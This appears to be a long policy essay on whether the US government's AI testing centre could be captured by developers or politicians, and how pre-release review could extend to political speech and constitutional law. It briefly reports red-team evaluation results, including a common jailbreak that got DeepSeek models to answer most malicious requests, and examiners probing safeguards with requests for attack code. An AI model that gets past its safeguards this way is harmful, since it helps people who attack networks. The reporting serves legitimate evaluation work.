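The centre relies on voluntary agreements for access to models. Examiners may worry that embarrassing a developer will lose them access to its next model, even if the developer never says so. But since June 2026, developers have also had reason to fear refusing, because the department that runs the centre can impose export controls. A large developer may still be able to bargain over the terms of a test, but refusing to be tested would be risky.

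The centre also needs expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Policymakers then ask the dominant companies for help, and those companies have a stake in the answer. CAISI is less exposed to this than most government offices. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that many people thought the centre had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI.

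Christiano's career also illustrates a problem with recruiting. The people best able to test a frontier model have often worked for a company that builds them, and may want to do so again. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible specialists are independent of the industry. The patent office study found that examiners favoured their future employers. An AI examiner has only a handful of likely employers, and she may have tested models from all of them.

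A government tester's incentives may be closer to a securities prosecutor's, since breaking a model's safeguards would show her skill to the developer's security team. Hoping for a job there would more plausibly make her lenient in judgements that don't display technical skill, such as whether a known weakness is serious enough to report to the White House.

### Do incumbents want licences to keep rivals out?

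In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. To critics, this looked like a market leader asking the state to control entry, as Stigler's theory predicts. Clément Delangue, who ran the open-source platform Hugging Face, objected that requiring a licence to train models would concentrate power in a few companies. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

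Altman had also told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source developers. His critics had interests of their own, since Hugging Face distributed open models and Meta released them. Wei and colleagues question whether some of companies' accusations of capture are sincere, and cite Delangue and LeCun among their examples.

Companies' later actions fit the theory only partly. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans and audits for the most expensive models, even though it might have burdened future rivals. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law whose heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Because that law mostly spares newcomers, it would be an unlikely choice for a company trying to exclude them.

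Only three interviewees in the 2024 study discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Most interviewees worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. One former staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing more while its competitors have to catch up. This could apply to pre-release review, because a developer with its own large testing team already has most of what examiners will ask for.

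Developers may also back oversight because of what they get in return. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. As introduced that year, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Developers could benefit from either arrangement even if it excluded no one. The people who might lose under SB 813 are those injured by a certified model.

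In June 2026 OpenAI called for the testing centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and its representatives urged officials to preserve the centre's power, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. This is weak evidence of capture, since a company hoping for a careless review would have little reason to want better-funded examiners. OpenAI may have thought the centre competent, or it may have preferred review by a civilian body that could not block a model over review by an intelligence agency with allies in the White House.

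The argument that regulation protects incumbents resurfaced in July, when officials were debating whether to restrict Chinese AI models. David Sacks, by then an outside White House adviser, argued that the push for restrictions mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition. But Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight* also reports that officials who feared harm to innovation had defeated several proposed restrictions, so the two companies had not obtained what Sacks said they wanted.

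Some companies outside AI might want to keep all AI developers out of their markets. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, health care providers and others, who could try to capture a central AI regulator. A review confined to cyberattacks would give them few grounds for objecting to a model, but a wider remit would give them more. For example, a lawyers' association could urge examiners to treat a model's legal advice as a danger to the public.

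### Would the cost of review favour large developers?

A fixed cost is easier for a large company to bear, but a review that covers only the most capable models exempts most small companies. Suppose each review costs the developer $5 million in staff time, security and computing power. The figures in this table are invented.

| Developer | Cost of building the model ($ million) | Above the threshold? | Review cost as a share of building cost |
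|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | 1,000 | Yes | 0.5% |
| Start-up with an ordinary chatbot | 20 | No | 0% |
| Company that matches last year's best model | 100 | Yes, if the threshold has not moved | 5% |
| Specialist whose small model is very good at hacking | 20 | Yes | 25% |

The review would barely affect competition among the leaders, because they have already spent far more on training than the review would cost. One economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter much "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". But the review would be a real burden for the two smaller developers above the threshold. The specialist's burden may be justified, because a cheap model that can break into hospital networks is as dangerous as an expensive one.

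The company in the third row presents a harder choice. Models become cheaper to build each year, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller developers. The NSA could raise it to cover only the leaders, but a model that could attack a hospital last year can still attack one today. Raising the threshold would make more sense if defenders had fixed the weaknesses that such models find, or if so many similar models were available that one more added little risk. Because the threshold is classified, smaller developers cannot tell whether the NSA is raising or lowering it.

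Waiting may hurt a newcomer more than the direct cost of the review does. A large developer can sell its older models during a 30-day review, but a newcomer with one product may have nothing to sell. If the newcomer spends $15 million a month on salaries and rented computers, the wait costs three times as much as the review. The harm would be smaller if the newcomer had already planned to spend those weeks on its own safety tests.

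The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, which would spare many smaller developers entirely. If that report is accurate, the administration's choice favours open-source competitors over the companies that critics accuse of capturing the process.

### Budget, directors and publications

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*, a November 2026 story, puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer had put it at about $15 million by including part of a federal loan, and the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that the UK spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

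A small budget makes the centre easier to ignore or influence, but it doesn't prove that anyone has captured it, since Congress has often given new agencies little money. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million for the centre and write its role into law. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million.

The centre has also lost two directors quickly. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, four days after he started. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months,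 and the administration did not explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, became acting director.

A conflict of interest could explain Burns's removal. He would have been judging his former employer's models, and selling his shares could not remove his friendships or his attachment to past work. Officials could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, though that would have excluded the director from some of the centre's most important cases. But a general rule against former employees of AI developers would also have raised questions about Christiano, who stayed. The comparison is imperfect because Christiano's job was less senior, but it suggests that the quarrel with Anthropic mattered.

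The administration also reduced what the public could learn about the centre's work. The Commerce Department announced its May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the announcement from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The June report in Hindustan Times attributed the removal to White House officials and said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while departments carried out Executive Order 14409. The centre continued testing internally.

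A short halt in publication was defensible because officials were designing a classified benchmark, and a public assessment might have disclosed how it worked or which attacks a model could perform. But the departments finished their framework in August, the same month Congress began asking about the missing reports, and the Associated Press found in November that publication had still not resumed. By then the order was a much less convincing explanation for the delay, though officials might have found another security reason.

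The centre's earlier reports also show how politicians can use an assessment without altering it. In 2025 the centre compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's conclusion that "American AI dominates". Even if every measurement were correct, readers would get a distorted picture if the government published only assessments that embarrassed foreign rivals.

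### Would the centre do better inside the White House?

In October a White House official said that the administration would move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported the official's explanation that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders should be closer to decision-makers. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. In November the Associated Press described an informal arrangement for reporting to a White House office, which may be part of the same plan.

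The official's reason is somewhat persuasive, because the centre had little influence where it was. Transformer reports that the centre was only marginally involved in the June decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, although it appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown. If its staff had been present when the decisions were made, they could have explained how little Amazon's bypass added to what other models could do. Supporters of the move also hope it will bring prominence and money, which would help.

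Britain provides a partial precedent. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of UK AISI, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute appears to have more influence across government than its American counterpart. A testing body can therefore be close to political leaders and still be useful. But the risk of capture depends on whether those leaders can change a finding or only hear it first. An examiner who briefs the president and then files the same report is harder to capture than one whose White House supervisor can edit the report before anyone else reads it.

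The move could also increase developers' influence. Technology executives already have access to senior White House officials, as Amazon's call in June showed. If those officials supervised the examiners directly, a developer could ask them to have a finding softened, without having to persuade the centre's technical staff. Political and industry capture could then occur together, with a company offering political support and an official protecting it from a bad result.

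### Has either kind of capture happened?

Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires evidence that someone deliberately and effectively moved policy away from the public interest. There is plenty of evidence that developers lobby, and good reason to think the centre needs them. But nobody has publicly identified a test that the centre weakened or a dangerous result that it ignored for a developer's benefit. The officials who restrained the centre in June also overrode OpenAI's wishes, which counts against the theory that OpenAI controlled them.

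The case for political capture is more complete. The public has an interest in a competent director who is not chosen or removed because of a president's quarrels, and in seeing the safety findings that officials can safely release. White House officials deliberately caused Burns's removal and the halt in publication, and both probably moved policy away from that interest. But the evidence about their motives comes mostly from unnamed sources, and it is much stronger for the removal than for the halt. It supports a charge of political interference in the centre's leadership, but does not establish that anyone changed a test result or that officials now control the centre for partisan ends.

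Several records would help to settle the matter, even if only congressional investigators with security clearances could read some of them.

| Question | Record | What would suggest capture |
|---|---|---|
| Did developers weaken the tests? | Dated drafts of the test criteria, with the comments of each developer | Examiners dropped a sound test after a developer objected, without a technical reason |
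| Did the prospect of a job influence examiners? | Examiners' findings and later employment | Examiners were more lenient than colleagues towards companies that later hired them |
| Why did Burns lose his job? | Messages about his removal and any advice from ethics lawyers | Officials discussed punishing Anthropic, or rejected an adequate plan to manage the conflict |
| Why did publication stop? | The instruction to the centre and the reports it withheld | Officials withheld harmless material that would have embarrassed the administration or a friendly company |
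| Did the White House alter findings? | Reports before and after White House officials saw them | Conclusions changed although the test data had not |

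## Could a narrow security review come to cover what models say?

Executive Order 14409 limits the American review to cyber capabilities, but examiners could easily use the same methods on other subjects if their remit allowed it. To check a model's safeguards, they can ask it for attack code and count how often it refuses. If they asked it about elections instead, they would learn which political answers it gives and which it avoids.

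### How a remit widens

Terms such as "national security" and "safety" are broad enough to cover political speech without a rule change. The Commerce Department's testing centre has already judged political answers on security grounds. Its 2025 mandate included looking for "malign foreign influence" in foreign AI systems, and that September it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. However, the centre acted openly and within its published mandate, and the models it tested were already public.

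Running the same test on an unreleased American model and asking the developer to change its answers would be a further step, so far hypothetical. Officials could argue that it addresses a security risk, because an American model could pick up foreign propaganda without its developer intending it. NYU News' *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* whose six studies found that state-coordinated media in training data influence a model's political answers, especially in that state's own language.

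A review's scope also widens when its threshold stays fixed while ordinary products grow past it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to test and report on it. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold when negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, but Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025. The effect of such growth on speech is hypothetical. If the NSA never raised its threshold and everyday chatbots became good enough at hacking to pass it, its examiners would be reviewing systems that millions of people use to read about politics.

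Officials have also treated an emergency measure as a precedent, as Emil Michael did with the June order against Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Lutnick went further than the order itself when he described how it ended. The website Freedom Bunker (2026) quotes him as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although no law required approval. Both men were talking about security, but it is not far-fetched to imagine officials also restricting a model abroad because it gave foreign users an embarrassing account of an American military operation.

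Examiners also have a reason to add tests, because they risk more blame for missing a harm than for causing a delay. Suppose they clear a model for cyber risk and it later gives thousands of voters the wrong polling date. A senator asks why they didn't test it on elections during the 30 days they had it, so they add election questions to the next review. Drug regulation provides a real example. Thalidomide was a safety failure, but the law Congress passed in response in 1962 also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Blame is probably less one-sided over speech, because a developer who has to change a political answer can complain of censorship, and many voters will take its side.

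A new administration may also change the aims of a testing body it inherits. Under President Biden, the AI Safety Institute's agreement with its outside research partners encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender or age. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that a new version of the agreement had dropped the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". Both administrations therefore gave the institute a goal about what models say. This is a real example, but the agreement guided researchers and did not set a test that a model had to pass.

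### China's review of political content

China makes the release of AI models conditional on the political content of their output. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. The Measures also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

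In China, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. That description fits almost any general chatbot. The provider first tests its own model, then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office with its test questions, blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data. Provincial officials run their own tests and pass the application to the national office. The Chinese term for this procedure means "filing", but it works like a licence because a provider cannot launch until the regulator accepts the application. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the procedure.

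The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from Alibaba, ByteDance and others with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model failed at first for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its competitors for advice, guessed at what to change, and passed on the second attempt months later.

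The provider's own tests are more predictable because a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes them. The standard, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of core socialist values, and the others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine.

| What the provider tests | Questions it must keep ready | Questions it must sample | Pass mark |
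|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses to answer questions about China. The test's questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects. The model has to answer nearly all of them, and the first test then applies to its answers. A developer therefore has to train the model to give acceptable political answers as well as to avoid forbidden ones.

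This regime covered political content from the start, and the Chinese government already required internet platforms to censor their users. It shows that a pre-release review can cover such content, but it is not evidence that a narrow review will expand to do so. The rules became a little narrower before they took effect. An April 2023 draft would have required an assessment for every service offered to the public. The final version required one only for services that could influence opinion, and exempted models that organisations develop or use without offering them to the public.

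### India's advisory of March 2024

India's government briefly tried to add a requirement for advance permission to rules written for online platforms. In February 2024, when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, Google's Gemini responded that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms in an advisory to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-testing" or unreliable. The ministry also told them not to let their models show bias or threaten the integrity of elections.

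Every language model is unreliable in some respect, so officials could have demanded an application for almost any of them. Start-ups and investors protested, and within days the minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead, but kept the language about bias and elections.

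This is the clearest case of a government moving from a complaint about one political answer towards control over releases, though it gave up that control within two weeks. The ministry could retreat easily because it had not yet hired examiners or approved any models, so no company had an approval to protect from competitors. A review that had run for several years would be harder to drop.

### American policies on political bias

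The Trump administration has two policies on the political content of models. Neither decides whether a developer may release one.

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which bars federal agencies from buying language models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Mondaq, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy*, 2026). The order calls for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and treats diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers. If an agency cancels a contract because a supplier breaks these principles, the supplier may have to pay for removing the model. But a developer that fails the test loses only the government's business, and the order says the government should be hesitant about regulating models in the private market.

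Neutrality could become a release condition, without anyone amending either order, if officials combined buying with testing. Suppose a national security agency wants to buy a model and, to save time, asks the examiners to add its neutrality questions to the 30-day cyber review. The model scores badly on neutrality, and the cyber tests then take longer than usual. The developer would have a reason to retrain the model, and the public would get the retrained version because the developer sells much the same model to everyone.

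The other policy comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC argues that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their products aim to give the best possible answer, so a company that secretly steers answers towards another goal misleads them. The proposal's example is a developer who trains a model to adjust factual answers to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices".

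Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC is concerned with deliberate choices to put something else ahead of accuracy, not with ordinary mistakes. Such choices may be common. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) includes among them configuring a system to avoid controversial topics or to limit the company's legal exposure. A company could avoid liability by disclosing these choices, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The more a model's aims depart from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure would have to be.

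Part of this theory is conventional. Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, agreed that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, which the FTC has already applied to false claims about how well AI products work. The same test is much harder to apply to politics. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The FTC could sometimes avoid that role. If a company advertised neutrality while its training instructions told the model to favour one party, the FTC could use those instructions to prove the deception without ruling on any particular answer. But where the promise is only implied, the FTC would need its own view of what counts as an undistorted answer.

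The proposal creates no new legal duties by itself, and Mint's *Everyone should be deeply suspicious* (2026) described it in September as not yet final. The FTC normally acts after a product is on sale, but there are two hypothetical ways it could get involved earlier. First, a settlement could require a single developer to have each new model checked for undisclosed bias before launch, since FTC settlements often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments. Second, the FTC has an official on the Super Intelligence Force, who could suggest asking about bias while examiners have a model for cyber tests.

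A state official has already used a similar argument. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to AI companies after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE, a free speech organisation, reports that Bailey called such an answer "objectively" wrong and cited Trump's decision to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. Bailey did not sue. FIRE infers that the threat created considerable pressure, but it does not identify an answer that changed as a result. The case shows how quickly an official can use a law about deceptive selling to dispute an opinion, since no fact settles how to rank presidents.

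### What each side fears

David Sacks expects Democrats to build a censorship regime. He left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March 2026, though Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) still described him in September as chair of the president's science and technology council. On the *All-In* podcast of 7 November, four days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, he forecast a federal department of AI that would have to approve every frontier model. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying, "You can't get a model released unless you address their concerns." He thought those concerns would be about disinformation, as they were when officials pressed social media companies during the COVID-19 pandemic. He put the chance of a major Democratic push for AI legislation at 100%.

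Sacks has good grounds for expecting proposals to block models. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could inspect laboratories and stop releases. Senior Republicans were also negotiating a bill that would allow the government to block unsafe models. Sacks has less evidence for his forecast of censorship. The Democratic plans that Freedom Bunker describes concern safety tests, liability and shutdowns, and it quotes no Democrat who wants examiners to check models for misinformation. Sacks's evidence is the pandemic, when officials did press platforms to remove posts. In 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, called the Biden administration's pressure "unacceptable and wrong".

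According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, short of the two thirds they would need in each chamber to override a veto. Trump's appointees will run the existing review until January 2029, the earliest a Democratic administration could inherit it.

Sacks's fear of censorship is compatible with his earlier complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation to shut out competitors, because a large developer might accept some control over its models' answers if the same agency kept its competitors out. He repeated the complaint in September, when he told the two companies to "stop pretending" that they needed an approval process.

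Civil-liberties groups worry about the officials who already hold power. The Cato Institute points out that no statute confines the government to the riskier uses of AI. This administration or any later one could therefore punish a developer whose model it considered "too woke" or a source of misinformation, and call it a security measure. In its comment on the FTC proposal, the American Civil Liberties Union stressed that people use the same models for both constitutionally protected speech and unprotected activities (ACLU (2026)). In a poll that FIRE commissioned in May 2025, 69% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials, though 41% thought it more important to protect people from misinformation than to protect free speech.

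A recent case outside AI supports the civil-liberties groups, though the account comes from a single commentator. *Censorship as a Service* (karat, 2026) reports that on 13 November the Trump administration accepted a permanent injunction against pressing Apple and Meta to remove an app and a Facebook group about immigration enforcement. Both companies had reportedly complied, but the app's developer and the group's organiser sued. They could sue because they knew what had been removed. If examiners persuaded an AI developer to soften a model's answers about immigration raids, no user could point to anything specific she had lost.

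On present evidence, the civil-liberties groups have the stronger case about what has already happened, because officials have restricted models without published criteria and have separately tried to influence how models answer political questions. The regime Sacks describes does not exist, but if Congress created an agency that could veto releases, its officials, whichever party they belonged to, would have a more powerful tool than the FTC's proposal or the procurement order.

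### Why a change in answers would be hard to trace

Governments may already influence what models say without reviewing them. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to judge its content decisions, tested widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict speech.

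The detailed results that the Oversight Board reports are more mixed. The models refused to give opinions about repressive governments about as often as they did about permissive ones. When they did answer, they were more likely to tell users to support governments that permit free speech, but also more likely to tell them not to protest against governments that restrict it. A model that advises against a protest in a dictatorship might be repeating the government's preferences, or it might be warning the user that protesters there go to prison.

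If a new American model gave gentler answers about the president than the previous one, outsiders could not tell from the answers alone whether examiners had asked for the change, because training data or the developer's own caution could have produced it too. They would need versions of the model from before and after the review, or records of what the examiners requested. A cyber review is easier to audit in this respect, because a safeguard against attack code should at least reduce the number of attacks that work.

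### Do such powers only grow?

A review can shrink as well as expand, since several governments have given up powers of this kind. India withdrew its permission requirement, Trump revoked the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, and the Clinton administration relaxed its encryption controls. DiResta recounts in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC also set aside an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, after the administration told it to review cases that might burden innovation.

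They are weaker evidence that speech is safe. India kept its language about bias and elections when it dropped the permission requirement. The FTC abandoned one theory about AI companies and then proposed another that reaches further into political content. At the AI Safety Institute, a new administration replaced a concern about discrimination with one about ideological bias. Someone who counted only repealed rules would record some of these changes as narrowing, although officials remained interested in what models say.

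Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) found that most governments' approaches to AI-generated content were narrow, aimed at problems such as impersonation, harassment and the protection of children, but that officials in some countries abused these laws to restrict expression. Narrow wording therefore offers some protection but does not rule out abuse, and the findings do not show how often such laws are abused.

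For the American review, a formal test of political answers seems unlikely in the next few years. Officials would have to put it in writing, and developers, civil-liberties groups and the opposing party could then attack it. A private request to change a few sensitive answers is more plausible, because an official could make it by phone while the developer was waiting for clearance. Its effects might also outlast that official's time in office. A later administration can repeal an order in a day, but a developer that had quietly retrained its model would have no obligation to restore the old answers, and users might not know they had changed.

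## What limits does the law place on conditions for release?

American law has no general rule against demanding unrelated concessions as a condition of release. A developer challenging such a demand would have to rely on doctrines that judges developed in cases about beach houses, paperback books and films. These doctrines are fairly strong when officials try to control speech, but they offer much less protection against a demand to build a factory.

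### Conditions on a permit

The closest rule comes from building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their part of the beach, arguing that the new house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Supreme Court ruled for the family because letting people walk along the beach would not restore the view from the road. A permit condition needs an "essential nexus", meaning a connection to the harm that would have justified refusing the permit. The commission could have asked for a public viewing spot instead.

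*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) also limited how much a government can demand. A shop owner in Oregon wanted a bigger store and a paved car park, and the city demanded some of her land for flood control and a cycle path before it would approve the work. Both demands were connected to the project, since paving increases runoff and a bigger store attracts traffic. But the city had found only that the path could offset some of the traffic, not that it would. The Court required the city to show "rough proportionality" between its demands and the harm from the particular project.

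In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner refused to pay for work on public wetlands miles from his land, so the district denied his permit. The Court held that both requirements still apply when officials deny a permit because the owner rejected their demand, and when the demand is for money.

This test would work quite well for conditions on a model's release. The nexus requirement would rule out concessions unrelated to the harm, and the proportionality requirement would limit the related ones. If examiners demanded a tenth of the developer's computing power for a year to retest one loophole, the demand would be related to the harm but out of proportion to it.

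Courts might not apply the test to AI, however. The Supreme Court has used it only for land-use permits. The test rests on the Fifth Amendment's rule that the government must pay for property it takes, so it covers only demands that would be a taking if officials ordered them outright. An order to hand over computers might qualify, but an order to retrain a model probably would not. Even *Koontz*, which applied the test to demands for money, depended on the payment's link to a specific piece of land.

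It is also unclear whether permission to sell a product is a benefit for which the government may demand something in return. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court allowed the government to use and disclose trade secrets that a pesticide maker, knowing the terms, had submitted to register its products. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to apply that reasoning to raisin sales, remarking that raisins are "a healthy snack" and not dangerous pesticides. Government lawyers would compare a frontier model to a pesticide, and the comparison is most convincing for a model that can break into hospital networks.

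A wider doctrine protects other constitutional rights by barring the government from denying people a benefit for exercising them, even if they had no claim to that benefit. The Court applied this rule in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972) to a Texas college teacher who said he had lost his job for criticising the college's governing board. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Although Congress could decide what its money paid for, it could not use that money to control what the groups said outside the programmes it funded.

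By the same reasoning, officials could not clear a model on condition that its developer stop criticising the president. If officials instead asked a developer to build a factory, the doctrine would not help the developer unless the request burdened a constitutional right. The developer's better argument would be that no statute authorised the demand. Agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and the Administrative Procedure Act usually lets courts set aside agency actions that exceed those powers.

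### Requests backed by threats

Officials who make a request instead of an order can still violate the First Amendment. A Rhode Island commission to protect young people's morals sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. It could not ban books, but its notices thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers visited afterwards to ask what the distributors had done. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, although the commission claimed only to give advice.

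The Supreme Court updated the rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously let the case go ahead. Officials may still try to persuade, so a plaintiff must show conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action made to punish or suppress speech. Judges can consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the person addressed, how that person understood the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

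A plaintiff can lose before a court considers any of these limits, as happened in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users complained that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Court ruled six to three that they had no standing to seek an injunction. They had not shown that officials caused the particular restrictions at issue, because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had started doing so before much of the pressure. They also had not shown that officials would probably cause similar harm again.

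A developer would find it easier than a user would to show that officials caused a change in a model, because the developer hears their demands directly and knows what the model was like beforehand. A user who only noticed that a new model had become less critical of the government would face the same difficulty as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

All three cases concern speech. Suppose an official tells a developer that its model will clear review sooner if the company builds a data centre in her home state. She has made a threat, but she hasn't tried to suppress what anyone says, so *Vullo* gives the developer little help. Bribery law might apply if she wanted something for herself or a friend, but prosecutors would have to bring that case.

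### Licences for speech

Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing a film in Baltimore without submitting it, although the state conceded that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure could keep a lawful film off the screen for months. The ruling requires a censor to either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. In court, the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film, and the court must decide promptly.

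If releasing a model counted as speech, the export control directive of June 2026 would have failed these requirements because it had no time limit and officials did not have to justify it to a judge. The review under Executive Order 14409 would be easier to defend as long as it remained voluntary.

The government could also argue that *Freedman* does not apply because a cyber review tests what a model can do, not which opinions it expresses. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require *Freedman*'s safeguards for permits to hold large events in a park, because officials were not judging the content of anyone's speech. It still required standards clear enough to guide officials and a way to challenge their decisions in court. The government would lose this argument if examiners began scoring a model's answers about elections.

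Courts have not settled whether a model is speech at all. The nearest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 two of three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him. They found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules restricted this expression while giving officials almost unlimited discretion, setting no firm deadline for appeals, and allowing no court review.

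The panel's opinion never became binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government then relaxed its rules. The panel had also stressed that it was not treating all software as expression.

A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because programmers can read each other's code but nobody can read an argument in billions of numbers. But developers choose how they want a model to answer, and its output is often language. Researchers also learn from published weights, much as cryptographers learned from Bernstein's code. This last argument helps open-weight developers most, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models.

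Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, agrees that the question is open but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. There is a practical case for this. If the government left out *Freedman*'s deadlines and court review, it might lose the whole licensing system if judges later decided that weights were speech, whereas it would lose little by including them even if judges decided that weights were not. The main drawback is that prompt court review would be difficult when the evidence is classified.

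### Why Anthropic won in California

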